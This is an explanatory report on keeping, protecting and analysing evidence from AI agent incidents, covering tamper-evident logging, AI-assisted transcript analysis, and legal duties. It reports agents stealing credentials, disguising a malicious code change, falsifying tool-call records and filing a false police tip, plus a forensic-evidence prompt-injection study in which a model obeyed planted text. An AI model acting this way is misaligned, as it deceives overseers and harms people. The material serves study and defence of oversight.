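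Privacy rules conflict with keeping a complete log. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends removing personal data before it reaches the log, because otherwise every later use of the log would raise a data protection problem. This protects people well, but it is irreversible, and a deleted name or email may later be needed as evidence.

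Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit log and replaces them with hashes. An investigator who already has a document can hash it and confirm that the agent received it, but cannot recover an unknown document from its hash. If Anthropic had kept only hashes, it could not have found the false police tip by reading its test records. The draft lets operators keep the full text in a separate store with tighter access, which seems better if the text is kept for as long as the log.

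Hashes also protect privacy less than the draft suggests. If an entry is the hash of a phone number, someone can recover the number by hashing every possible number until a result matches the entry. The draft's claim that nobody can recover the original from the hash is true of long, unpredictable text.

Under the draft, when an operator has to erase an entry, a marker replaces it that keeps the entry's number and time and gives a reason for the deletion. Investigators can then distinguish a declared erasure from an unexplained gap. However, the marker does not have to name the person who ordered the deletion, which an investigator would want to know.

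AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Sharif suggests at least six months, or 12 months for high-risk systems. *When the AI lies to its own logs* estimates that in many organisations the relevant data expires within 7 to 30 days.

A 30-day retention limit would have deleted the original records of the false police tip and two other events of 2026. OpenAI's agents left their first known notes on Artifactory 69 days before the company linked its agents to Hugging Face, and Anthropic's January break-in came to light at least six months after it happened. A 90-day limit would have preserved the records of the tip and the notes, and a 12-month limit would have preserved all three.

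Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that the operator extends when an investigation begins, and longer retention from the start for riskier uses, such as letting agents spend money. Operators should also be careful about what they class as debugging data, because logs from the scaffolding are the best evidence of whether it caused an incident, though they may seem disposable after two weeks.

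Trade secrets limit who can examine a log, because it may contain the operator's instructions and software design, as well as the model's reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted, but readers cannot check this.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to have more than logs, including interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. An operator therefore has to preserve the model as well as its version number, since nobody can rerun a deleted prototype.

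Finally, a complete log is an attractive target for thieves. It may contain private documents, the agent's reasoning and details of what each credential can do, from which an intruder could learn a lot about the organisation. The log should identify each credential without containing the secret itself. Otherwise, an agent or intruder that gets into the log can act under other agents' names, and later entries will attribute those actions to the wrong agent.

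## Making a log tamper-evident

Even if an agent cannot reach its own log, an intruder, an employee or an operator with something to hide may be able to change it later. Cryptography cannot stop people from altering or destroying a file they hold, but several cryptographic methods can make the change detectable. Most of these methods are decades old, and recent systems for AI agents mainly combine them.

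### The hash chain

A cryptographic hash function computes the short fingerprints, or hashes, that police take of copied disks. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any length.

In a hash chain, each entry contains a link, which is the hash of the whole entry before it:

linkᵢ = H(entryᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. Each entry includes a link to the one before it, so the hash of the latest entry depends on every earlier entry. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

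Suppose the log from the supplier case has four entries. The agent opens the supplier list (1), changes the bank account number of supplier 114 (2), emails a confirmation (3) and ends the session (4). Later, someone edits entry 2 so that it records a change of delivery address. The hashes below are invented and have only two characters, where a real one would have 64.

| Check | Original log | Only entry 2 changed | Links in 3 and 4 recalculated too |
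|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of entry 1 against the link in entry 2 | 3c = 3c | 3c = 3c | 3c = 3c |
| Hash of entry 2 against the link in entry 3 | a7 = a7 | e1 ≠ a7 | e1 = e1 |
| Hash of entry 3 against the link in entry 4 | 5d = 5d | 5d = 5d | 2b = 2b |
| Hash of entry 4 against a copy kept elsewhere | 90 = 90 | 90 = 90 | 76 ≠ 90 |

If the forger changes only entry 2, verification fails at entry 3, whose link no longer matches. If the forger also recalculates the later links, every check inside the log passes. An investigator can then detect the forgery only by comparing the final hash with a copy of the original final hash, kept where the forger could not change it.

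In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed those at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. But the test did not recalculate the later links after tampering. A forger who did so would have passed a plain chain's checks at any position.

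A link can break without tampering. Two programs may store the same entry with its fields in a different order and so produce different hashes. To prevent this, agent log formats usually prescribe one exact way of writing an entry. Software bugs can also break a chain. Under Sharif's draft, verifiers are to flag any mismatch as tampering, but it would be safer to report a broken chain and then look for the cause.

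Lawfully erasing an entry also breaks the chain. In the draft, the marker that replaces an erased entry includes the original entry's hash, so a verifier can accept the mismatch. But the draft does not require a new signature on the marker, so someone with write access could replace an entry they want to hide with a marker. The log would still verify, although the deletion would be visible.

### Keys that change after every entry

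A recorder can also protect an entry with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the entry and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. An ordinary key gives little protection after a break-in, because an intruder who finds it on the machine can create valid tags for false entries bearing any date.

Bellare and Yee addressed this in 1997 with the idea of forward integrity, meaning that a break-in today must not let the intruder forge yesterday's entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a way to achieve it. The recorder shares a first key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. It then does three things for each entry:

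1. It extends a hash chain: Yᵢ = H(Yᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ), where ‖ means "joined to".
2. It computes a tag: Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Yᵢ).
3. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and erases Aᵢ.

An intruder who takes over just after entry 1,000 finds only the key A₁₀₀₁. To forge entry 900, the intruder would need A₉₀₀, and would have to run the hash function backwards 101 times to get it. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

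The intruder can delete old entries but cannot write valid replacements. When the log ends normally, the recorder writes a closing entry and erases the last key, so nobody can later shorten the log and write a valid closing entry at an earlier point.

The protection covers only entries made before the break-in, because afterwards the intruder controls what the machine writes. Kelsey repeated this warning in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), saying that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". This limit is serious for agents, since an agent may take over a machine before doing what an investigator most wants to know about. Schneier and Kelsey advise sending entries to the trusted machine more often where break-ins are more likely.

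Anyone who holds A₀ can also forge the entire log, so the method doesn't protect against a dishonest operator that keeps the key. An outsider could hold the key instead, or the recorder could use digital signatures, like those proposed for agents' web traffic, which a verifier can check without the secret key.

Small design choices can undo the protection. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder could delete the newest entries and leave a shortened log with an older tag that still matched it. Their system, Nitro, encrypts the stored tags.

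### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow because the verifier needs a hash for every entry between that one and the latest hash. In a log of a million entries, this means half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) greatly reduces the number of hashes needed by using a Merkle tree. The log's keeper hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left.

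A very similar tree is used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which website owners can look for security certificates that someone has wrongly issued in their name. Following the definition by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the tree for four entries is:

a = H(0 ‖ entry₁), b = H(0 ‖ entry₂), c = H(0 ‖ entry₃), d = H(0 ‖ entry₄)

p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), q = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)

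root = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree by giving the reader the other hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. For entry 3, these are d and p. The reader hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the root that the reader already trusts, the entry is in the log and unchanged.

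Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, a proof needs about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes, compared with as much as 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

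A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since the reader last looked. Suppose the reader kept the root of the four entries above, and the log now has seven. The keeper supplies a hash, r, that covers entries 5 to 7, and the reader computes H(1 ‖ old root ‖ r). If the result equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed. The reader does not need to see those entries to check this. Other cases take more hashes, but the proof for a log of a million entries never takes more than 21, or 672 bytes.

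Crosby and Wallach also found a way to prove that a search result is complete. Each entry can have a label, such as "payment", and each point in the tree records whether any entry below it has that label. An investigator who asks for every payment gets a list and a proof that the keeper left out no entry with that label. The same technique lets a keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. Both proofs depend on correct labels, so a payment labelled as an email would be missing from the investigator's list.

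### Publishing the root

A root covers only the entries that existed when the keeper computed it. If 50 entries arrive every minute and the keeper publishes the root every ten minutes, up to 500 recent entries are not yet covered. An intruder who takes over just before the next publication could change or remove them without contradicting any published root.

The keeper needs to publish the root somewhere the keeper cannot later change it, such as a newspaper, which Crosby and Wallach mention. For agents at the top two of its five trust levels, Sharif's draft recommends a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs a hash together with the time. A timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time, which can help prove that an approval came before the action.

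Bindschaedler and colleagues publish roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many parties copy. They measured the work involved on a test network and estimated a cost of $6.89 for each root on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. For the log with 50 entries a minute, those estimates give:

| Root published | Most entries exposed | Cheaper network, per day | Ethereum, per day |
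|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 3,000 | $0.06 | $165 |
| Every 10 minutes | 500 | $0.33 | $991 |
| Every minute | 50 | $3.30 | $9,914 |

Blockchain fees fluctuate, so the difference between the two networks matters more than the exact sums. On the cheaper network, cost would be a weak reason for an operator to leave hours of activity exposed to tampering.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on an intermediary they all trust. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say that a blockchain needs no prior agreement, but this is only partly right, because readers still have to know which account belongs to the operator. If the log's entries are lost, they cannot be recovered from a published root, which shows only that the log existed.

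### Preventing two versions of the log

A dishonest keeper could create a split view by maintaining two valid trees and showing one to the police and the other to a customer. Each reader's inclusion and consistency proofs would pass. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, comparing the roots with published ones exposed all the split views, while neither the chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any.

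Another solution is to have independent witnesses check each new root. A witness receives the root with a consistency proof and compares it with the last root it approved. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the witness signs the new root only if the two are consistent. Readers then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose readers require signatures from *k* of *m* witnesses. If two conflicting roots both have enough signatures, at least 2*k* − *m* witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of ten, at least five would have to be dishonest or compromised. With a requirement of seven, the keeper could show each version to a separate group of seven and deceive readers without any dishonest witness. The calculation assumes that all readers rely on the same 15 witnesses.

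Transparency.dev reports that trusted people hold 15 small witness devices, and that all of them depend on the reputation of one team, TrustFabric. The devices amount to fewer than 15 independent witnesses, because a fault in their shared software could affect every one.

Operators can also witness each other's logs. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's design, two machines exchange their current hashes, and each enters the other's hash in its own log. Neither operator could then rewrite its history unnoticed without the other's help. This would suit companies whose agents often work together, since they already have a reason to keep records of each other's requests.

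### Write-once storage and trusted hardware

Detecting a deletion does not bring back the missing entry. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion requires physical media that nobody can rewrite, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Crosby and Wallach's tree suits write-once storage well because the hash for a completed part of the tree never changes. Someone could still destroy or replace the whole disk, but the replacement would not match a root hash published earlier.

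Some systems use special hardware to send each log entry to write-once storage before the computer continues. Zhao and colleagues consider this very secure, but slow under heavy load and impractical for most ordinary and cloud computers.

Trusted hardware can also protect the recorder. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. It can produce a signed statement, or attestation, of exactly which program is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in such an environment, so that an outsider could check that the operator had not replaced the gateway with a version that skips entries. They have not built this, and the design would still depend on the security of the hardware and its signing key.

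*Right to History* describes PunkGo, a system that runs on a person's own computer and records agents' actions in a Merkle tree that the agents cannot edit. But anyone with administrator rights, which on a home computer normally includes the owner, can stop PunkGo, alter the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Without roots held elsewhere, the log can help an honest owner find out what an agent did, but it is weak evidence for anyone who suspects the owner.

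### What a successful check establishes

| Method | Old entries unchanged | Newest entries not cut off | All readers see the same log | Every event entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with no outside copy | Only if the forger left later links alone | No | No | No |
| Changing keys | Yes, up to the break-in | Yes, if the log has to continue or close properly | No | No |
| Merkle tree with a published root | Yes, up to that root | Up to that root | Only if all readers use the same root | No |
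| Enough outside witnesses | Yes, up to the last root they signed | Up to that root | Yes | No |
| Write-once storage | Yes, unless someone replaces the disk | Yes, once written | No | No |
| Gateway on trusted hardware | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Mostly, for actions that go through it |

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. The falsified tool-call records in OpenAI's transcripts would have passed every check in the table, so investigators still need to compare entries with independent records.

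Finding events that nobody logged also requires an outside record. An operator can make omissions less likely by routing every tool call through the recorder and numbering the entries. One draft submitted to the IETF proposes an independent custodian that checks the hash chain, the order of the timestamps and whether the sequence is complete. A missing number would show that somebody had withheld an entry, but an action that bypassed the recorder would leave no gap in the numbering.

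The remedies for the newest entries are frequent publication and a closing entry. Sharif's draft recommends that the closing entry give the number of entries in the session. If the closing entry is missing, the log may have been cut off or the agent may have crashed. The draft suggests that a monitoring system then add a substitute. The substitute does not prove that the agent crashed, because the monitoring system would also add one to a log that had been cut off.

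### What it costs, and systems built for agents

| System | Measured cost or speed |
|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach's tree | 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if signing is done elsewhere |
| QuickLog2, tested by Zhao and colleagues | 16% to 895% as much processor time as the work it was recording |
| Nitro | 2 to 10 times better performance than earlier systems on realistic work, 10 to 25 times under stress |
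| PunkGo | Under 1.3 milliseconds for a typical action, about 400 actions a second |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for a typical entry |

QuickLog2 and Nitro record the basic operations of a whole computer, which can produce a huge number of entries. An agent makes far fewer tool calls, and each usually takes much longer than a millisecond, so protecting its log adds relatively little time.

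Losing entries under heavy load is a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues found that other logging systems lost 31% to 98% of entries in conditions where Nitro lost almost none. If a system drops an entry before hashing it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, so a log can pass every check even if it is missing most of what happened.

The figures for Agent Flight Recorder overstate the time and storage that protection adds, because they include what any log would need. An unprotected log took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per entry, so the protection and the more detailed format together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to prepare a root for publication. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, and the real coding runs contained only 38 events.

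At 512 bytes each, 50 entries a minute take up about 37 megabytes a day. That is affordable for almost any company.

Agent Flight Recorder also addresses some of the confidentiality concerns that make operators reluctant to share logs. It encrypts each entry with a separate key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The auditor can decrypt those three and use inclusion proofs to confirm that they are the originals. The auditor should choose the entries, because an operator could disclose only genuine entries and still leave out the incriminating ones.

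The system leaves the model's reasoning text out of the log, partly because of intellectual property and privacy concerns. An operator that wants to keep the text as evidence of why an agent acted could encrypt it, store it separately and put only its hash in the log.

*NovaFabric* describes sealing the record of a whole run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. It presents this combination as its contribution and says the signing methods are not new. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the operator runs the log within its own systems, readers must still trust the operator. A buyer should therefore ask who outside the company holds the Merkle roots before asking which hash function a product uses.

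Another draft submitted to the IETF describes an auditing architecture for agents in which attestation is optional.

### Whether anyone checks

Tamper-evident logging is useful for oversight only if somebody checks the log and can act on the result. Crosby and Wallach state the first condition as "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." If a keeper knows that nobody will check a root, it can change the entries the root covers without being caught.

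A log that publishes a root every ten minutes produces 144 a day. At 672 bytes per consistency proof, an auditor could check them all with less than 100 kilobytes of data. Checking only a sample would save almost no data and could miss a split view that the keeper maintained only briefly. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget one or more of the necessary checks because they assume the other checks have already verified the log. Someone also has to read the entries to find any break-in they record.

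Published roots would have let METR check afterwards that nobody had edited OpenAI's stored transcripts. But better cryptography would not have made OpenAI's staff act on the June alert or helped Anthropic find the false police tip sooner.

Tamper-evident logs plausibly deter tampering, but there is little direct evidence that they do. An employee who knows that an outsider holds yesterday's root has a good reason not to rewrite yesterday's log. The prospect of detection may also influence some agents, like the one in METR's study that expected an edit to be detectable. Neither argument applies to an intruder who expects to be gone before anyone checks.

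Certificate Transparency's designers intended browsers eventually to reject any certificate that was not in a log, which would give the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them. Agent logs lack this incentive, but an operator could create a similar one by having the tool gateway refuse every action until the log returns an inclusion proof. The gateway should not accept a promise to add the entry later. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that software relying on newer transparency logs checks actual inclusion proofs, unlike in Certificate Transparency.

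The operator also needs to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. At a minimum, someone should preserve every copy of the log, compare them to find where they diverge, and restrict the agent's access until the cause is clear. The alert should also go to an outside auditor, because an operator that has altered its own log has a reason to ignore the alert.

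## Using AI models to analyse the evidence

An incident involving hundreds of agents may produce far more logs than people can read. The Hugging Face inquiry had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. METR had three people on site for six days. Even at one million tokens per transcript, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each, or 65,000 hours for all of them.

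METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. By the last visit, OpenAI let the agents process 400 million tokens a minute, so they could read the same 1.3 billion tokens in a few minutes. OpenAI supplied METR with free credits, of which it used roughly $400,000 worth, and METR took no payment.

OpenAI also had to switch off the safeguards that restrict cybersecurity work, because they had interfered with the analysis. Investigators who expect to rely on a hosted model should arrange this kind of access before an incident.

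### How the agents searched the transcripts

METR ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. The model listed the most relevant entries in each stretch of transcript, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, then wrote its conclusions. The investigators also read parts of many transcripts, but the agents had usually chosen those parts.

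The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. METR ran out of time to read much of what some searches produced.

Some of METR's conclusions therefore depend heavily on the agents' classifications. For example, the finding that the attackers mainly wanted information about the scorer comes partly from an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysis found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in task solutions or other agents' runs. To separate the two motives, it relies on the model's estimate of each agent's main reason, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The finding is plausible, but less certain than the attribution of messages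 to individual agents.

### The errors METR caught

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early graph, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that proved unfounded when checked, though it also found real conflicts between agents. METR expects that it missed other errors.

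Missed evidence is harder to notice than invented evidence, because there is nothing to inspect. In the early attempt to trace 15 messages about the attack, METR's search identified only half as many writers as OpenAI's more detailed search of the same transcripts. This gives a rough idea of how much a search can miss, but METR later improved its method, and 15 messages are too few for a reliable error rate.

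GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

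This bias matters more for intent than for attribution. An investigator can check who submitted the change against Hugging Face's records without relying on the summary. Evidence of intent comes mostly from reasoning text, and a sympathetic summary can present an excuse as the real explanation. METR warned that its anecdotes might be too charitable about deception and also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

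METR seems right to believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. METR also seems right to say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

### Investigating with a model involved in the incident

GPT-5.6 Sol helped investigate the attack it had taken part in. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, and worried that reading about agents working together might make it more likely to side with those agents. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have spotted any.

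METR caught several ordinary mistakes by the model, while deliberate deception remains only a possibility. Because of that possibility, negative findings from an involved model deserve less weight than positive ones. An investigator could check a reported falsified tool call by looking at the entry, but there was no entry to check when the model reported that no agent had successfully edited its transcript. A model protecting the agents would have given the same answer as an honest one that found nothing.

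A model from another developer would have reduced this risk, but using one through its developer's service would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided that by running an open-weight model on its own machines. That model might have been worse at the analysis, but it could still have rechecked the most important negative findings.

### Evidence that carries instructions

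A suspect who expects an AI model to examine a device can leave text on it for the model to read. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rule-based forensic tools, human examiners and models as readers of evidence, which may perceive the same file differently. For instance, a text-only model cannot see what a photograph shows, and an examiner may never open a file that the model has read. The paper calls such a difference a perception gap. The gap is most dangerous when planted content reaches the model but not the examiner who would have recognised it.

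Planted text can contain a false claim or an instruction. A false claim can mislead a person as easily as a model. An instruction is mainly a threat to the model, because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as the same kind of text and may follow a planted instruction that a human examiner would not.

To test the danger, the researchers made disk images containing invented evidence and planted text files in plain view. A small open-weight model on the examiner's computer read the evidence through Autopsy, a forensic program that gave it read-only access. In two of the three tests, the researchers gave the model another ability that a real examiner might allow.

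| Aim of the planted text | Extra ability | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Change a conclusion | None | Gave a wrong answer about what two photographs showed |
| Alter the examiner's files | Writing files | Saved a false warning that the evidence was unreliable |
| Alert the suspect | Network access | Contacted an outside server |

In the network test, the model identified in its reasoning that the text might be an attack but complied anyway. An examiner therefore cannot rely on a model to disregard text it has identified as a possible attack. In the photograph test, the answer mentioned the planted file, so an attentive examiner could have caught the error.

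These results show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would work. Each came from a single run on one small model. In broader testing, at least one attack also succeeded on four of five other local models. The researchers give no success rates, however, and did not test large commercial models. Many attempts failed because the model never opened the planted file, and the attacks succeeded less often on larger models. Breitinger and colleagues also cite a study in which planted comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing code.

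Cutting off network access would have stopped the third attack, and strict limits on writing files would have contained the second, but neither protects the model's conclusions. The researchers tested only one defence, letting the model see the photographs. One of the two models then rejected the planted text and pointed out the contradiction. The other defences are reasonable but unproven.

The Hugging Face evidence posed a related, unplanned risk because the analysis agents had to read a message board full of requests and assignments addressed to AI agents.

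### A working procedure

Breitinger and colleagues conclude that a model's output is "a hypothesis to verify rather than a finding to report". The five steps below are one way to verify it.

1. Preserve the originals. Hash the evidence before any model reads it, and give the model a read-only copy. Keep a record of the analysis too, including the model version, its instructions and its full output. METR no longer remembers some of its early searches, and it left OpenAI's offices without collecting some reasoning text that it later wanted.

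2. Keep evidence apart from instructions. The software should mark everything from the case as material to analyse, not orders to follow. According to Breitinger and colleagues, an earlier study found that marking untrusted text cut successful attacks from over 50% to below 2%, though a fixed marking is less reliable against someone who knows it. The model should have no network access and should be able to write only to a folder for its notes. Before the real work starts, a harmless test instruction in a dummy file can reveal whether the set-up obeys text in the evidence.

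3. Use a second, unrelated model, and don't show it the first one's conclusions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a study of how well a model predicts people's answers from interviews, used an auditor from a different model family because models tend to favour their own family's output. For one audit, the researchers withheld both the predictions and the correct answers, so that hindsight could not influence it. Disagreement between two models tells an investigator where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have believed the same false entry.

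4. Trace each finding to its source. Every claim should come with an exact quotation and its location, and an ordinary program should check that the quotation is really there. The interview study did this and found no invented quotations. The check catches fabrication but not misreading, so a person still has to read the important passages in context. The misleading account of the malicious change at Hugging Face could have passed with every quotation correct.

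5. Check a random sample by hand, including passages in which the model found nothing. At ten minutes each, 300 passages would take 50 hours, about as long as reading one transcript in full. As with log entries, a clean sample of that size suggests a rate below 1%, here of passages in which the model missed something. Investigators should also test the search on examples they have already found by other means.

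The last step is still necessary when a model has scored well on other data. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a model's error rate as a judge can depend on which transcripts it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not apply to another. It recommends choosing the sample at random with known probabilities, which lets investigators check more of the important passages and still calculate an overall error rate. The paper does not test the full method on real agent evaluations with live AI judges.

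### Where AI strengthens forensics

AI models are already useful for investigating incidents, especially when they have a starting point such as a security alert. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten cloud machines that the researchers had compromised, along with alerts from a security product. Each model had to work out what had happened and plan the repairs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on any machine.

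On average, the models detected 75.4% of the items the researchers checked for relating to the intrusion itself, but only 58.8% of those relating to the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access. They followed up alerts well but were worse at finding intrusions that had triggered none. This weakness is important because someone hiding evidence will try to avoid triggering alerts. The test dates from July 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

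*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 794 cases based on real incident patterns. The same team built the agent at Amazon Web Services. It recognised 97.1% of real incidents, dismissed 73.4% of false alarms and found an average of 5.67 new pieces of evidence per case. The agent was therefore about 3.7 times as likely to call something an incident when it was one as when it was a false alarm (97.1 ÷ 26.6).

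The agent's flags are useful for deciding what to examine first, but they are not proof. If one alert in ten were real, 1,000 alerts would include 100 incidents, of which the agent would flag about 97. It would also flag about 239 of the 900 false alarms, so only 29% of the flagged alerts would be real.

AI can also find problems that don't show up in summary figures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used AI to check 6,390 transcripts of AI tests. They found that one model had submitted a refusal as its answer on roughly 30% of its tasks. Anyone who saw only the pass rate could have concluded that the model was unable to do those tasks, when it had refused to do them.

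A striking forensic result of 2026 concerned a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in digital signatures, that the US government adopted in 2000. Each curve depends on a starting number, or seed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about. The suspicion was not absurd, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out.

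The best evidence of the seeds' origin had been the memory of Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his recollection that they came from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People spent years trying to guess the phrase. Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning this theory, and that the model solved it in under half an hour. The theory was wrong, so leaving it out may well have helped.

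The NSA produced the seeds with an ordinary random number generator, which it started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The program took 20 bytes of output at a time and tested each group as a seed until it found a valid curve. The seed for P-256, one of the standard curves, was the 1,842nd group from a run started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

Readers can accept this without trusting Claude. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he reproduced the seeds with a separate program he wrote, and that he paid out the bounty he had announced three years earlier. The match cannot reasonably be a coincidence. There are about 63 million seconds in two years, and none of the seeds Valsorda lists for published curves came later than about the 7,000th group, which gives some 440 billion candidates out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The chance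 of matching even one unrelated seed is therefore less than one in 10³⁶.

The result also makes deliberate weakening much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had chosen the starting times freely, it would have had barely 30 bits of choice, or about a billion options. In 2017, two cryptographers described a method of planting a weakness that relied on 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options. The program also produces valid seeds that the NSA never published, roughly as many as it did publish, and Valsorda found no good reason why the NSA skipped them.

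## Meeting duties to keep, report and share evidence

Investigators can analyse only records that someone has kept and is willing to hand over. In the AI incidents of 2026, companies mostly kept and shared evidence voluntarily. European and American laws now require some of this, but the most detailed European rules do not apply yet, and the American state laws require a short report rather than the underlying records.

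| Rule | Who it covers | What they must do | Time limit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Keep automatic logs | At least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | In practice, from the same dates |
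| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Now |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Now |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |

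### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act's detailed logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems. An agent's log could probably comply without containing the model's reasoning text or the exact instructions it received.

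Article 19 requires the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to keep these logs. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The duty covers only logs under their control and lasts at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough for the false police tip, but perhaps not for Anthropic's January break-in.

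Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

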